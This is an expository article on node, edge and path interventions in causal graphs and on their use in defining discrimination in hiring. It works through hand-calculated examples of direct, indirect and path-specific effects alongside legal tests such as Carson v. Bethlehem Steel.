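# Node, edge and path interventions in causal graphs and their use in defining fairness

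## Causal graphs and interventions on a whole variable

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Researchers use causal graphs to work out what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value, which is called an intervention. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, distinguished three kinds. A node intervention sets a variable to one value for everything it affects. An edge intervention can set it to different values for different outgoing arrows, and a path intervention can do so for different chains of arrows. Researchers who study discrimination can use edge and path interventions to define exactly what it means for a decision to depend on race or sex through some routes and not others.

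Hiring is the standard example. An employer may prefer applicants who hold a qualification that the job needs, even if more men than women hold it, but may not prefer men as such. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, sex, religion or national origin. It does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, according to a headnote to a 1971 Supreme Court ruling in the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's copy, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co. Decision*. A gap between the hiring rates of men and women might come from the qualification, a preference for men, or both. A definition of fairness that permits hiring based on the qualification but forbids a preference for men has to separate their effects.

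In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, decided in April 1996, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit wrote that the central question in any employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had remained the same". Cathy Carson, a white worker dismissed during her probation, blamed the dismissal on her race. She lost because she had not produced enough evidence that race was the real reason. The court also gave an example of a case that would succeed. If an employer keeps white workers who rank in the top half of the staff but keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter, a black worker at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker of the same rank would keep.

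The Supreme Court gave a similar instruction in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020): "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*). European Directive 2006/54/EC similarly defines direct sex discrimination partly by how a person of the other sex "would be treated in a comparable situation". *Fair Enough?* (2023) discusses this directive alongside the Carson test.

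The phrase "everything else" in the Carson test is hard to apply because sex influences schooling, choice of occupation and much of what appears on a CV. If an applicant had been of the other sex from birth, many of these things would have changed too, so somebody has to decide what to hold fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) reads the test as a rough definition of the direct effect of sex on hiring. On that reading, the court is asking how sex affects the decision when qualifications stay as they were, leaving aside how sex affects qualifications and how qualifications affect hiring.

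### Graphs and structural equations

A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions are not supposed to depend. M is a qualification and Y is the hiring decision. If sex may affect who holds the qualification, and both may affect the decision, the graph has the arrows A→M, M→Y and A→Y. The parents of a variable are the variables with an arrow straight into it, so A and M are the parents of Y. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and none may lead from a variable back to itself. This graph has two directed paths from A to Y, A→Y and A→M→Y. M is a mediator because A affects it and it affects Y.

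The graph represents a set of structural equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its parents and a noise term for whatever the graph leaves out. For hiring, the equation would be Y = f(A, M, U), where U might be the impression the applicant made at interview. The graph shows the inputs to each function but not the function itself.

An arrow from one variable to another is a weak assumption, because the function that determines the second variable may ignore the first. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that the strong assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out any direct influence. In a discrimination case, an analyst who left out A→Y would be assuming that the employer never responds directly to sex, which is usually the point in dispute.

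Causal graphs go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. In the same decade, the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced a notation for the outcomes that the same unit would have under different treatments. The two traditions developed largely separately, but Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020), in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, treat them as conceptually equivalent. One can derive the hypothetical outcomes from the equations, or start with the outcomes and write them as equations.

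### Setting a variable everywhere

A node intervention replaces the equation for one variable, A, with a constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(a). The value Y then takes is called its response to the intervention, or its potential outcome, and is written Y(a). For example, if A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and Y is whether the employer hires the applicant, then Y(0) for a woman who applied is whether the employer would have hired her had she been a man. This includes the effect of any difference that being a man would have made to her qualifications.

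Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen define the response by recursive substitution. Take the parents of Y. Those that the intervention sets receive the value it gives them. The others receive the value they would have had under the same intervention, and to find that value one repeats the step with their own parents. The procedure must stop, because the graph has no cycles. In the hiring graph, A is a parent of Y and takes the value a. M is also a parent of Y, and since the intervention does not set M directly, M takes the value M(a). So

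Y(a) = Y(a, M(a)).

A node intervention that sets A, a person's sex, to a does so for both Y and M, so the response of Y is Y(a, M(a)). The nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a′)) combines two different settings of A, so it is not the response to any node intervention on A.

The average of Y(a) over all applicants, E[Y(a)], is the share whom the employer would hire if all of them had A = a. The difference E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] is the average total effect of A on Y, which much of the literature calls the average causal effect. Pearl describes the total effect as the easiest causal quantity to interpret, define and estimate. A randomised experiment on A would measure this effect.

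### Confounding and identification

No one can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person, so the total effect has to be estimated from data on different people, plus assumptions. An effect is identified if an analyst could compute it from the full distribution of the observed data and the assumptions of the causal model. If it is not identified, two versions of the model can imply the same distribution of observed data but different effects, and more data of the same kind will not show which version is right.

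The most familiar obstacle is confounding, which arises when something other than the effect of A on Y makes the two vary together. In a medical example from Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, doctors tend to give one of two drugs to their sicker patients, so fewer of the patients who take it survive, even if it is the better drug. There is no confounding given a set of variables C if Y(a) is independent of A among people with the same values of C. "Confounder" has proved harder to define than "confounding". In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) compared six candidate definitions and chose to define a confounder as a member of some minimal set of prior variables that suffices to remove confounding, where minimal means that the set would no longer suffice without any one of its members.

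*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) gives a numerical example in which the protected attribute is a prior conviction, on which some American states forbid employers to discriminate. Half of the people are men, and 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one; for women the figures are 1% and 5%. The raw hiring rates are nearly equal, at 5.95% for people with a conviction and 5.15% for people without. Sex confounds this comparison and hides the employer's strong preference for people without a conviction, because almost everyone with a conviction is a man and the employer favours men. If everyone had a conviction, the hiring rate would be 3.5%, and if no one had one, it would be 12.5%.

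To get the 3.5% and the 12.5%, Nabi and Shpitser average the rates for men and women using the shares of men and women in the whole population, and not their shares among people with or without a conviction. The general rule is the adjustment formula:

E[Y(a)] = Σ_c E[Y | A = a, C = c] P(C = c).

It holds when C blocks every backdoor path, meaning every path between A and Y that starts with an arrow into A. A mediator instead lies on a path that starts with an arrow out of A, and adjusting for it removes part of the total effect.

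When A is sex, Nabi and Shpitser argue that confounding is not a concern, because sex is randomised at conception and so shares no cause with the hiring decision. Two steps then identify the mean response, E[Y(a)]. First, Y(a) is independent of A, so E[Y(a)] equals E[Y(a) | A = a]. Second, for people whose sex is a, Y(a) is the outcome they had, an assumption known as consistency, so this equals E[Y | A = a]. The hiring rate among women is therefore also the rate that would result if every applicant were a woman. In larger graphs, with several variables set at different points, a general rule called the g-formula identifies the response.

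The argument from conception is persuasive for a whole population but much less so for a pool of applicants. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out that, for law school, it implies that the men who applied would all still have gone to college and taken the admission test had they been born female, and that their grades would have been indistinguishable from those of the women who did apply. This would plainly have been false in the 1950s, when many women had poor access to higher education. The argument can fail today for the same reason if women and men face different obstacles before they apply. Fawkes and colleagues accept near-randomness only for birth sex in the general population, and they think it much less reasonable for race.

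### The hiring example

A hiring example that can be computed by hand is enough to compare the three kinds of intervention. A is sex (0 for a man, 1 for a woman), M is whether the person holds a licence relevant to the job, and Y is whether they are hired. As in the graph above, the arrows are A→M, M→Y and A→Y.

| | Share with a licence | Hiring probability with a licence | Hiring probability without a licence |
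|---|---|---|---|
| Men (A = 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Women (A = 1) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose that there is no confounding and that no one has selected who enters the pool. Setting A to 0 for everyone gives every applicant a man's chance of a licence and a man's treatment by the employer:

E[Y(0)] = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38.

Setting A to 1 gives

E[Y(1)] = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The average total effect of being a woman rather than a man is 0.18 − 0.38 = −0.20, or twenty fewer hires per hundred applicants.

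That figure depends on the assumption about the pool. If half of the women without a licence never applied, about 57% of the remaining women would hold one, and their hiring rate would rise to about 0.21. The observed gap would shrink from 0.20 to 0.17, even though the employer treated each kind of applicant as before.

Structural equations that reproduce the table show what the intervention does to individuals. In these equations, each applicant has two independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An applicant gets the licence if the first number is below 0.6 for a man or 0.4 for a woman, and gets the job if the second is below the hiring probability in the table. An applicant with the numbers 0.5 and 0.25 would get both the licence and the job as a man, but neither as a woman. An applicant with 0.3 and 0.35 would get the licence either way, but the job only as a man. Y(0) is 1 and Y(1) is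 0 for both applicants, so a node intervention on sex gives the same result for each. But as a woman with a licence, who has a hiring probability of 0.3, the first applicant would get the job because 0.25 is below 0.3, and the second would not because 0.35 is above it.

*PC-Fairness* (2019) defines the total effect as the effect of an intervention along all the causal paths from A to Y, so this average doesn't show how much each path contributes. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a simplified model of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely to get in. Let α be the direct advantage of being a man, λ the extra probability that a man applies to a science department, and β the advantage of applying to one. The gap is then α + λβ. The values α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7 produce the 14-point gap with no direct advantage, but α = 0.14 and β = 0 would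 produce the same gap through direct advantage alone.

Two other employers consider the same applicants. The first hires everyone with a licence and no one without, so it hires 60% of men and 40% of women. It passes the Carson test as Pearl reads it, because changing an applicant's sex while holding the licence fixed never changes its decision. The second ignores the licence and hires 38% of men and 18% of women, so it fails the test. The total effect of sex is −0.20 at both firms, as it is for the employer in the table, so we cannot tell from the total effect alone how much of it came through the licence.

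## Edge interventions and direct and indirect effects

An edge intervention sets a variable separately for each arrow that leaves it. An analyst can therefore change the sex to which an employer responds without changing the effect of sex on who gets a licence. This can distinguish two employers with the same total effect of sex.

### Setting a variable arrow by arrow

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen define an edge intervention as a set of arrows and, for each arrow, a value for the variable at its source. Two arrows with the same source can have different values. In the hiring graph, an analyst might set A→Y to 1 and A→M to 0. The employer then treats every applicant as a woman, but every applicant has had a man's chance of getting a licence.

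Recursive substitution gives the response to an edge intervention, as it does for a node intervention, but the analyst assigns values to arrows instead of nodes. For example, the analyst might set A to a for the arrow A→Y and to a′ for the arrow A→M.

1. The parents of Y are A and M. The arrow A→Y is in the set, so A enters the equation for Y with the value a.
2. The arrow M→Y is not in the set, so M enters with whatever value it has under the same edge intervention.
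3. The only parent of M is A, and the arrow A→M has the value a′, so M takes the value M(a′).

The response of Y is therefore the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a′)). If a = a′, it reduces to Y(a), the response to an ordinary node intervention.

An arrow outside the set still transmits the actual value of its source. If the analyst sets only A→Y to 1, the response is Y(1, M), which means the employer treats everyone as a woman while the applicants keep their actual licences. The applicants' sex also stays as it was, whereas Pearl's do(a) overwrites it. *Info Intervention* (Gong and Zhu, 2019) builds a framework on this difference. Its intervention leaves a variable alone and sends a chosen value to the variables it affects. A "precision" version sends the value to only some of them, which amounts to an edge intervention. The framework also allows an arrow to transmit an altered version of the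 actual value, such as a product's price plus one dollar, instead of a constant.

Y(1, M(0)) differs between the two applicants from the earlier example, although a node intervention on sex gave identical results for both. It is 1 for the applicant with the random numbers 0.5 and 0.25, who loses the job because being a woman affects whether she has the licence. It is 0 for the applicant with 0.3 and 0.35, who loses the job because of how the employer treats women.

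### Natural direct and indirect effects

Averaged over all applicants, the nested counterfactual combines men's licences with the employer's treatment of women:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

This sum is an instance of the mediation formula, which is valid here because the two random numbers in the structural equations are independent. The hiring rate is 0.38 when everyone is a man and 0.18 when everyone is a woman, a total effect of −0.20. Changing only the employer's treatment lowers the rate from 0.38 to 0.22, the result of the sum, so the direct effect is −0.16. Changing the licences as well lowers it to 0.18, an indirect effect of −0.04.

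The same calculation separates the two employers whom the total effect could not.

| Employer | E[Y(0)] | E[Y(1, M(0))] | E[Y(1)] | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires everyone with a licence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Ignores the licence | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Original example | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.18 | −0.16 | −0.04 |

This way of splitting an effect goes back to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992), which was written for epidemiologists and called the direct part the pure direct effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains it with a trial of an anti-smoking programme that reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. The pure direct effect is the difference between a smoker's risk of a heart attack if they continue smoking and their risk if they quit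 but have the blood pressure that continued smoking would have produced. This is the effect of quitting with its influence on blood pressure blocked.

Pearl adopted the definition in 2001 and renamed it the natural direct effect. With men as the reference group, he interprets it as the change in men's hiring if employers were told to treat men's applications as though they came from women. He also defined a natural indirect effect, which is the change in men's hiring if men had the same distribution of qualifications as women but employers still treated them as men. He had previously thought that the indirect effect had no operational meaning, because holding other variables constant cannot switch off the arrow A→Y. Nested counterfactuals solved this problem by changing the input to an equation without holding any variable constant.

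Splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts is often too coarse for assessing fairness. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) objects that the natural indirect effect does not separate explainable differences from indirect discrimination. Suppose that sex affects both the licence and the number of career breaks, N, that neither affects the other, and that the employer marks applicants down for breaks. If the licence is a legitimate requirement and the penalty for breaks is not, the indirect effect includes both a legitimate and an illegitimate influence. An edge intervention can separate them. Setting A→Y and A→N to 1 and A→M to 0 gives Y(1, M(0), N(1)). Comparing this with Y(0) measures the combined effect of sex through the employer's preference and career breaks, excluding its effect through the licence.

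### Why the split depends on the order

The calculation above changed the employer's treatment first and the licences afterwards. An analyst could equally start with the licences. Giving everyone a woman's chance of a licence, while the employer still treats everyone as a man, produces

E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32.

The indirect effect is now 0.32 − 0.38 = −0.06, and the direct effect is 0.18 − 0.32 = −0.14. They still add up to −0.20.

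| Quantity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)] | −0.16 |
| Total indirect effect | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))] | −0.04 |
| Pure indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)] | −0.06 |
| Total direct effect | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0, M(1))] | −0.14 |

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes the four quantities by labelling both direct and indirect effects "pure" or "total". Much of the literature drops these labels, so the same name can refer to different quantities. In this example, Pearl's natural indirect effect is −0.06, but Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that equals −0.04.

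The order matters because sex and the licence interact. Being a woman lowers the chance of being hired by 0.2 with a licence but by only 0.1 without one. If the treatment changes first, 60% of applicants hold a licence and face the larger penalty, compared with 40% if the licences change first. If the employer hired 40% of women with a licence instead of 30%, the penalty would be 0.1 for everyone, and both orders would give a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of −0.06.

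The structural equations show which applicants move from one column to the other. Out of every hundred, twenty would get the job as a man and lose it as a woman:

- Twelve would lose it only because of the employer's treatment.
- Two would lose it only because of the licence.
- Four would lose it if either the treatment or the licence changed, even if the other stayed the same.
- Two would lose it only if both changed.

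Changing the treatment first counts the group of four as direct and the last two as indirect, which gives 16 direct and 4 indirect. Changing the licences first does the opposite and gives 14 and 6. For these six people, it makes little sense to say the job was lost through one route alone. Other structural equations could fit the same hiring table with different group sizes, but the difference in size between these two groups would still average two per hundred.

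*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for this difference, which it calls the mediated interaction:

E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))] + E[Y(0, M(0))] = 0.18 − 0.32 − 0.22 + 0.38 = 0.02.

One can report the interaction separately instead of assigning it to either route. The total effect of −0.20 is then the sum of Pearl's natural direct effect (−0.16), his natural indirect effect (−0.06) and the interaction (+0.02). The two natural effects alone add up to −0.22. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change, from women's licences to men's under the treatment of women, raises hiring by 0.04, and −0.16 − 0.04 = −0.20. In a linear model without interaction, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the two natural effects add up to the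 total.

In extreme cases, the entire effect can come from the interaction between the direct and indirect routes. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie of a drug that activates a protein and then acts with it against a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein affects the disease without the other, so Pearl's direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works. An analyst who insisted on splitting the total effect in two could assign all of it to whichever route changed last.

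In a discrimination case, the question in dispute can determine which sex the comparison starts from. A woman who applies the Carson test to her own rejection keeps her actual licence status and supposes that the employer had treated her as a man. Treating all the women this way would raise their hiring rate from 0.18 to 0.32, or by 14 percentage points. Pearl starts from men and supposes that the employer treated them as women, which lowers their hiring rate by 16 points. Both are direct effects of sex on hiring, and both seem like fair translations of the court's words. An analyst who reports only one of them should at least say whose qualifications it holds fixed.

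### Holding the mediator at a fixed value

Another way to isolate the arrow A→Y is to give everyone the same value of the mediator. The controlled direct effect is

E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)],

where m is a value that the analyst chooses. It needs only node interventions, one on A and one on M. In the hiring example, it is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.20 if everyone has a licence and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.10 if no one does. With interaction, as Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation* notes, there are as many controlled direct effects as there are levels of the mediator.

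The natural direct effect is a weighted average of these controlled direct effects. Weighting by men's licence rates gives 0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.4 × (−0.10) = −0.16, and weighting by women's gives −0.14. This average can hide opposite preferences. If the employer hired 50% of women without a licence and every other rate stayed the same, the controlled direct effects would be −0.20 with a licence and +0.30 without one. The natural direct effect, weighted by men's licence rates, would then be zero even though the firm responds strongly to sex.

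Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive and the natural effect descriptive. He describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if prescribed a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero for this patient, because it is defined with aspirin held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the analyst fixes aspirin at a positive dose. Someone deciding whether to recommend aspirin would want the controlled effect. A manufacturer planning to remove the side effect that makes patients take aspirin would want the natural effect, since some patients would still take aspirin for other reasons.

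In the hiring example, part of the gap comes through licences, but a programme that gave everybody a licence would leave the gap at 20 points. This employer favours men most strongly among licence holders, and if everybody had a licence it would hire 50% of men and 30% of women.

The controlled direct effect has no matching controlled indirect effect. Fixing M disables the route A→M→Y but can't disable A→Y, so subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not in general give the effect through the licence. If M is fixed so that everyone is licensed, the subtraction gives zero, even though licences plainly matter to this employer. The subtraction does work in linear models without interaction, because the controlled and natural direct effects are then equal. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, this is why earlier researchers working with linear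 equations had not needed to distinguish them.

The same work describes another reading of "had the mediator remained unchanged", which considers only the people whose mediator would be the same under both values of A. In the example, forty applicants in a hundred would have a licence whether they were men or women, and forty would not have one in either case. The direct effect is −0.20 in one group and −0.10 in the other. This reading avoids imagining a person with a licence status they would not have had, but it leaves out the twenty applicants whose licence depends on their sex. Nobody can tell from the data who belongs to each group, since no one observes the same person as both a man and a woman.

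### Replacing what an arrow transmits with noise

Natural effects compare two chosen values of A. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) proposes a measure of an arrow's strength that treats all values alike. It involves cutting the arrow and giving its target an independent random draw from the source variable's distribution in the population, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, older people request a vaccine more often but benefit from it less. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to distributing the same number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for one.

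Suppose that half of the applicants in the hiring example are women. If noise replaces the signal along A→Y, the employer responds to a sex drawn at random, so it hires 40% of licence holders and 15% of everyone else, whatever their actual sex. Men are still more likely to have a licence, so their hiring rate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30, compared with 0.25 for women. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05.

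The remaining gap of 0.05 lies halfway between the two indirect effects, 0.06 and 0.04, because the noise amounts to setting A→Y to 0 for a random half of the applicants and to 1 for the other half. An analyst who uses noise doesn't have to decide which sex is the reference, but the result depends on the proportions of men and women among the applicants. If 80% of the applicants were men, the remaining gap would be 0.056.

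Pearl suggested that the natural indirect effect would predict the difference that remained if the law prevented employers from learning an applicant's sex. With men as the reference, the predicted difference is 0.06, which assumes that an employer who does not know an applicant's sex treats everyone as a man. If the employer guessed at random, the difference would be 0.05, and a real employer might do neither.

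Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of an arrow by how far the probability distribution before the cut is from the one after it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For A→Y in the example with equal numbers of men and women, the strength is about 0.022 bits. It would be positive even for the employer whose opposite preferences cancel out. But because it is never negative, it doesn't show which sex the employer favours, which a court would want to know.

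Díaz uses noise in a way that preserves the direction of the effect. He compares the covariance of A and Y, a measure of how they vary together, with and without the noise. In the example, noise on A→Y removes three quarters of the covariance, and the removed part is negative because the employer disfavours women. Díaz also draws the random value from people who share the applicant's background characteristics, whereas Janzing and colleagues draw it from the whole population. When those characteristics are common causes of A and Y, the association they create remains after Díaz's intervention, and the analyst can treat it as confounding.

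In Díaz's illustration, gender affects wages partly through people's field of study. Replacing gender with a random draw along the arrow into field of study represents a world in which people choose and enter fields as if their actual gender played no role, although their gender has not changed. The comparison makes sense only for groups, because for any one person the random draw may match their actual gender, in which case the intervention changes nothing.

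### Mechanisms that node interventions cannot tell apart

Edge interventions can also distinguish mechanisms that look identical under every node intervention available to an analyst. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. One model adds y and z, then multiplies the sum by x. The other adds the products xy and xz. Since x(y + z) = xy + xz, an analyst who can set only x, y and z and see only the final output cannot tell the models apart.

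When x = 2 and y = z = 1, both models produce 4. If we replace x by 3 only on the arrow into the multiplication by y in the second model, the other multiplication still receives 2, so the output is 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. The first model has only one multiplication, and replacing x by 3 on the arrow into it gives 3 × (1 + 1) = 6.

The example works only if the analyst cannot set the intermediate results. If the analyst could set those too, node interventions could separate the models. Similarly, giving everyone a licence would distinguish the two employers with equal total effects, because the one who hires on the licence would start hiring everybody and the other would hire the same people as before. An edge intervention is more useful when nobody can set the mediator, or when the aim is to find out how much each route contributes while people keep the qualifications they would naturally have.

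An edge intervention also requires more knowledge of the mechanism. Orujlu and colleagues point out that different internal arrangements can produce the same overall relation between inputs and output, so the result of changing one arrow depends on which arrangement the analyst assumes. They recommend tying each arrow to a physical channel that an experimenter could act on, such as a synapse between two nerve cells. In hiring, the entry for sex on an application form might serve the same purpose.

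## Path interventions and the hierarchy of the three kinds

An edge intervention could separate career breaks from the licence because neither affected the other. When one mediator affects another, two paths from the protected attribute can share their first arrow and split later. An edge intervention assigns a single value to that arrow, so both paths receive the same value. A path intervention assigns a value to each whole path, so the two values can differ.

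### Four routes from sex to a construction job

Nabi and Shpitser give the example of hiring at a construction labour agency. A is the applicant's sex, M is the number of children, W is the result of a strength test, and Y is the hiring decision. Sex can affect all three of the other variables. The number of children can affect the test result and the decision, and the test result can affect the decision. Four directed paths therefore lead from A to Y:

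- A→Y, the agency's response to sex itself.
- A→M→Y, its response to the number of children.
- A→W→Y, the effect of sex on strength, which the agency tests.
- A→M→W→Y, the effect of children on the test result, perhaps because parents have less time to train.

Their graph also has an unobserved common cause of M and Y, which adds no directed path from A.

Nabi and Shpitser think that neither sex nor the number of children should influence the decision, but that a construction firm may reasonably require strength. The status of the path A→M→W→Y, which runs through both the number of children and the test, is less clear.

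In an invented example, an applicant is a woman with two children who would have had none as a man. Her test score is W = 80 − 12A − 4M, where A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and M is her number of children. The agency rates her at W − 6A − 3M and hires anyone with a rating of at least 65. As a man, she would score 80 and get a rating of 80. As a woman, she scores 60 and gets a rating of 48, so the agency rejects her. All four routes contribute to the 32-point difference in rating.

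| Route | Effect on her rating |
|---|---|
| A→Y | −6 |
| A→M→Y | 2 × (−3) = −6 |
| A→W→Y | −12 |
| A→M→W→Y | 2 × (−4) = −8 |

Three arrows leave A, so an edge intervention on sex has three values to choose. If A→Y carries a₁, A→M carries a₂ and A→W carries a₃, the response is

Y(a₁, M(a₂), W(a₃, M(a₂))).

The term M(a₂) appears twice because the agency and the strength test both respond to the same number of children. Since A has two values, an edge intervention allows eight combinations of values. Setting the four paths separately would allow sixteen, but an edge intervention cannot produce the eight in which A→M→Y and A→M→W→Y take different values.

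Suppose that a tribunal wants to know whether the agency would have hired her if the forbidden routes had carried a man's value. It sets A→Y and A→M→Y to 0 and A→W→Y to 1. If it also forbids A→M→W→Y, it can use an edge intervention with A→M set to 0. Her rating is then 80 − 12 = 68, and she gets the job. If it permits A→M→W→Y, it needs the response

Y(0, M(0), W(1, M(1))),

in which the agency sees an applicant with no children but her test result reflects two. Her rating is then 80 − 12 − 8 = 60, and the agency rejects her. No setting of the three arrows out of A produces this response. With A→M set to 1, the rating would be 54, because the agency's penalty for children would come back in.

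For one person whose structural equations are known, an analyst could instead set the arrow M→Y to zero children. This is an edge intervention on M, and it gives the same rating of 60. But men in a real pool of applicants have different numbers of children, so no single constant on M→Y can replace M(0).

Writing out the nested expression also helps to catch mistakes. Nabi and Shpitser say that the effect to minimise in this example is

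E[Y(0, M(0), W(1, M(0)))] − E[Y(0)],

in the notation used here. This changes sex only along A→W→Y, which is the route they consider reasonable. For the applicant above it is the 12 points lost through strength. The other 20 points, between a rating of 68 and her actual 48, contain the routes they object to, along with the disputed A→M→W→Y.

### The definition of a path intervention

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen define a path intervention as a set of directed paths and, for each path, a value for the variable at its start. The set must be proper, meaning that no path in it is the beginning of another. For example, A→M and A→M→Y cannot both be in the set. If the analyst assigned 1 to A→M and 0 to A→M→Y, the two assignments would conflict over the number of children that the agency sees. A→M→Y and A→M→W→Y can both be in the set, because neither is the beginning of the other. A set of one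 path is always proper, and so is a set of single arrows.

The response again comes from recursive substitution. If a parent of Y has a single-arrow path to Y in the set, it enters the equation for Y with the value that the path carries. Any other parent enters with its own response, but its response to a modified set of paths, because only some of the original instructions concern the route through that parent into Y. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call the modification a funnel operator. For the arrow M→Y, it works as follows:

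1. Shorten every path that ends in M→Y so that it ends at M, and keep its value.
2. Delete every other path that runs through M.
3. Leave the remaining paths as they are.

Suppose the four paths in the construction example have the values a₁ for A→Y, a₂ for A→M→Y, a₃ for A→W→Y and a₄ for A→M→W→Y. The parents of Y are A, M and W. For A, we use the value a₁, because A→Y is in the set. For M and W, we apply the funnel operator, and for W we apply it again to its own parent M.

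| Arrow | A→Y | A→M→Y | A→W→Y | A→M→W→Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M→Y | unchanged | becomes A→M | unchanged | deleted |
| W→Y | unchanged | unchanged | becomes A→W | becomes A→M→W |
| M→W, after W→Y | unchanged | deleted | still A→W | becomes A→M |

In the first row, the set now contains A→M with the value a₂, so the agency sees M(a₂). In the second row, A→W has the value a₃, so A enters the equation for W as a₃. M→W is not in the set, so the recursion continues to the third row, where A→M has the value a₄. The test therefore responds to M(a₄), and the whole response is

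Y(a₁, M(a₂), W(a₃, M(a₄))).

The deletions keep the set proper. In the third row, A→M→W has become A→M. If A→M→Y had stayed in the set, the set would no longer be proper, because A→M is the beginning of A→M→Y. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that the funnel operator always turns a proper set into a proper set, so two conflicting instructions never arise in the recursion.

As with edge interventions, a path outside the set transmits the actual value of its source. If the analyst assigns 1 to A→M→Y and no value to the other paths, the response is Y(A, M(1), W). The agency then sees the number of children the applicant would have as a woman, along with the applicant's actual sex and test result.

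A path-specific effect compares two such responses. The usual version is the average response when the chosen routes have the value 1 and the others have the value 0, minus the average response when every route has the value 0. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also define a version in which the other routes keep their natural values, which is suited to comparisons with the population as it is.

As with direct and indirect effects, the size of a path-specific effect can depend on what the other routes carry. Four routes can change one at a time in 24 orders. *G-Computation to Causal Mediation Analysis With Sequential Multiple Mediators*, a study of hepatitis C and liver cancer, has the same four-route structure and fixes one order, starting with the direct route. In the construction example, the equations are linear, so the order does not affect how many points each route takes off the applicant's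 rating, but it does affect which route makes her lose the job. If strength changes first, her rating falls to 68 and she keeps the job until another route changes. If strength changes last, she has already lost the job, because the other three routes have lowered her rating to 60.

### How the three kinds fit together

In a 2016 paper in the *Annals of Statistics*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe a hierarchy in which node interventions are a special case of edge interventions, and edge interventions are a special case of path interventions. In the construction example, each step up the hierarchy lets the analyst choose more values separately.

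| Intervention on A | Response of Y | Separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Y(a, M(a), W(a, M(a))) | 1 |
| Edge | Y(a₁, M(a₂), W(a₃, M(a₂))) | 3 |
| Path | Y(a₁, M(a₂), W(a₃, M(a₄))) | 4 |

An edge intervention can reproduce a node intervention on A by assigning the same value a to every arrow that leaves A. Each variable that A affects directly then receives a, as it would under do(a). The other equations are the same in both cases, so every variable further downstream also has the same response. If the node intervention also sets M to m, every arrow that leaves M carries m, and the value on A→M no longer affects Y.

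To turn an edge intervention into a path intervention, the analyst gives each path to Y the value of its first arrow. For example, instead of setting A→M to 1, the analyst sets both A→M→Y and A→M→W→Y to 1. The resulting set is proper, because a path that passed through Y and returned to it would need a cycle. The funnel operator shortens paths only from the Y end, so the first arrow keeps its value until the recursion reaches M, which takes the value M(1) on both paths.

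An edge intervention can be written as a node intervention on Y's causes only if it is node consistent for Y. This means that, for every variable it sets, it includes all the arrows through which that variable can still affect Y and gives them the same value. Setting A→Y, A→M and A→W to 1 is node consistent and has the same effect on Y as do(1). Setting A→Y to 1 and the other two to 0 is not node consistent, and neither is setting A→Y alone to 1, because the other arrows would transmit the applicant's actual sex.

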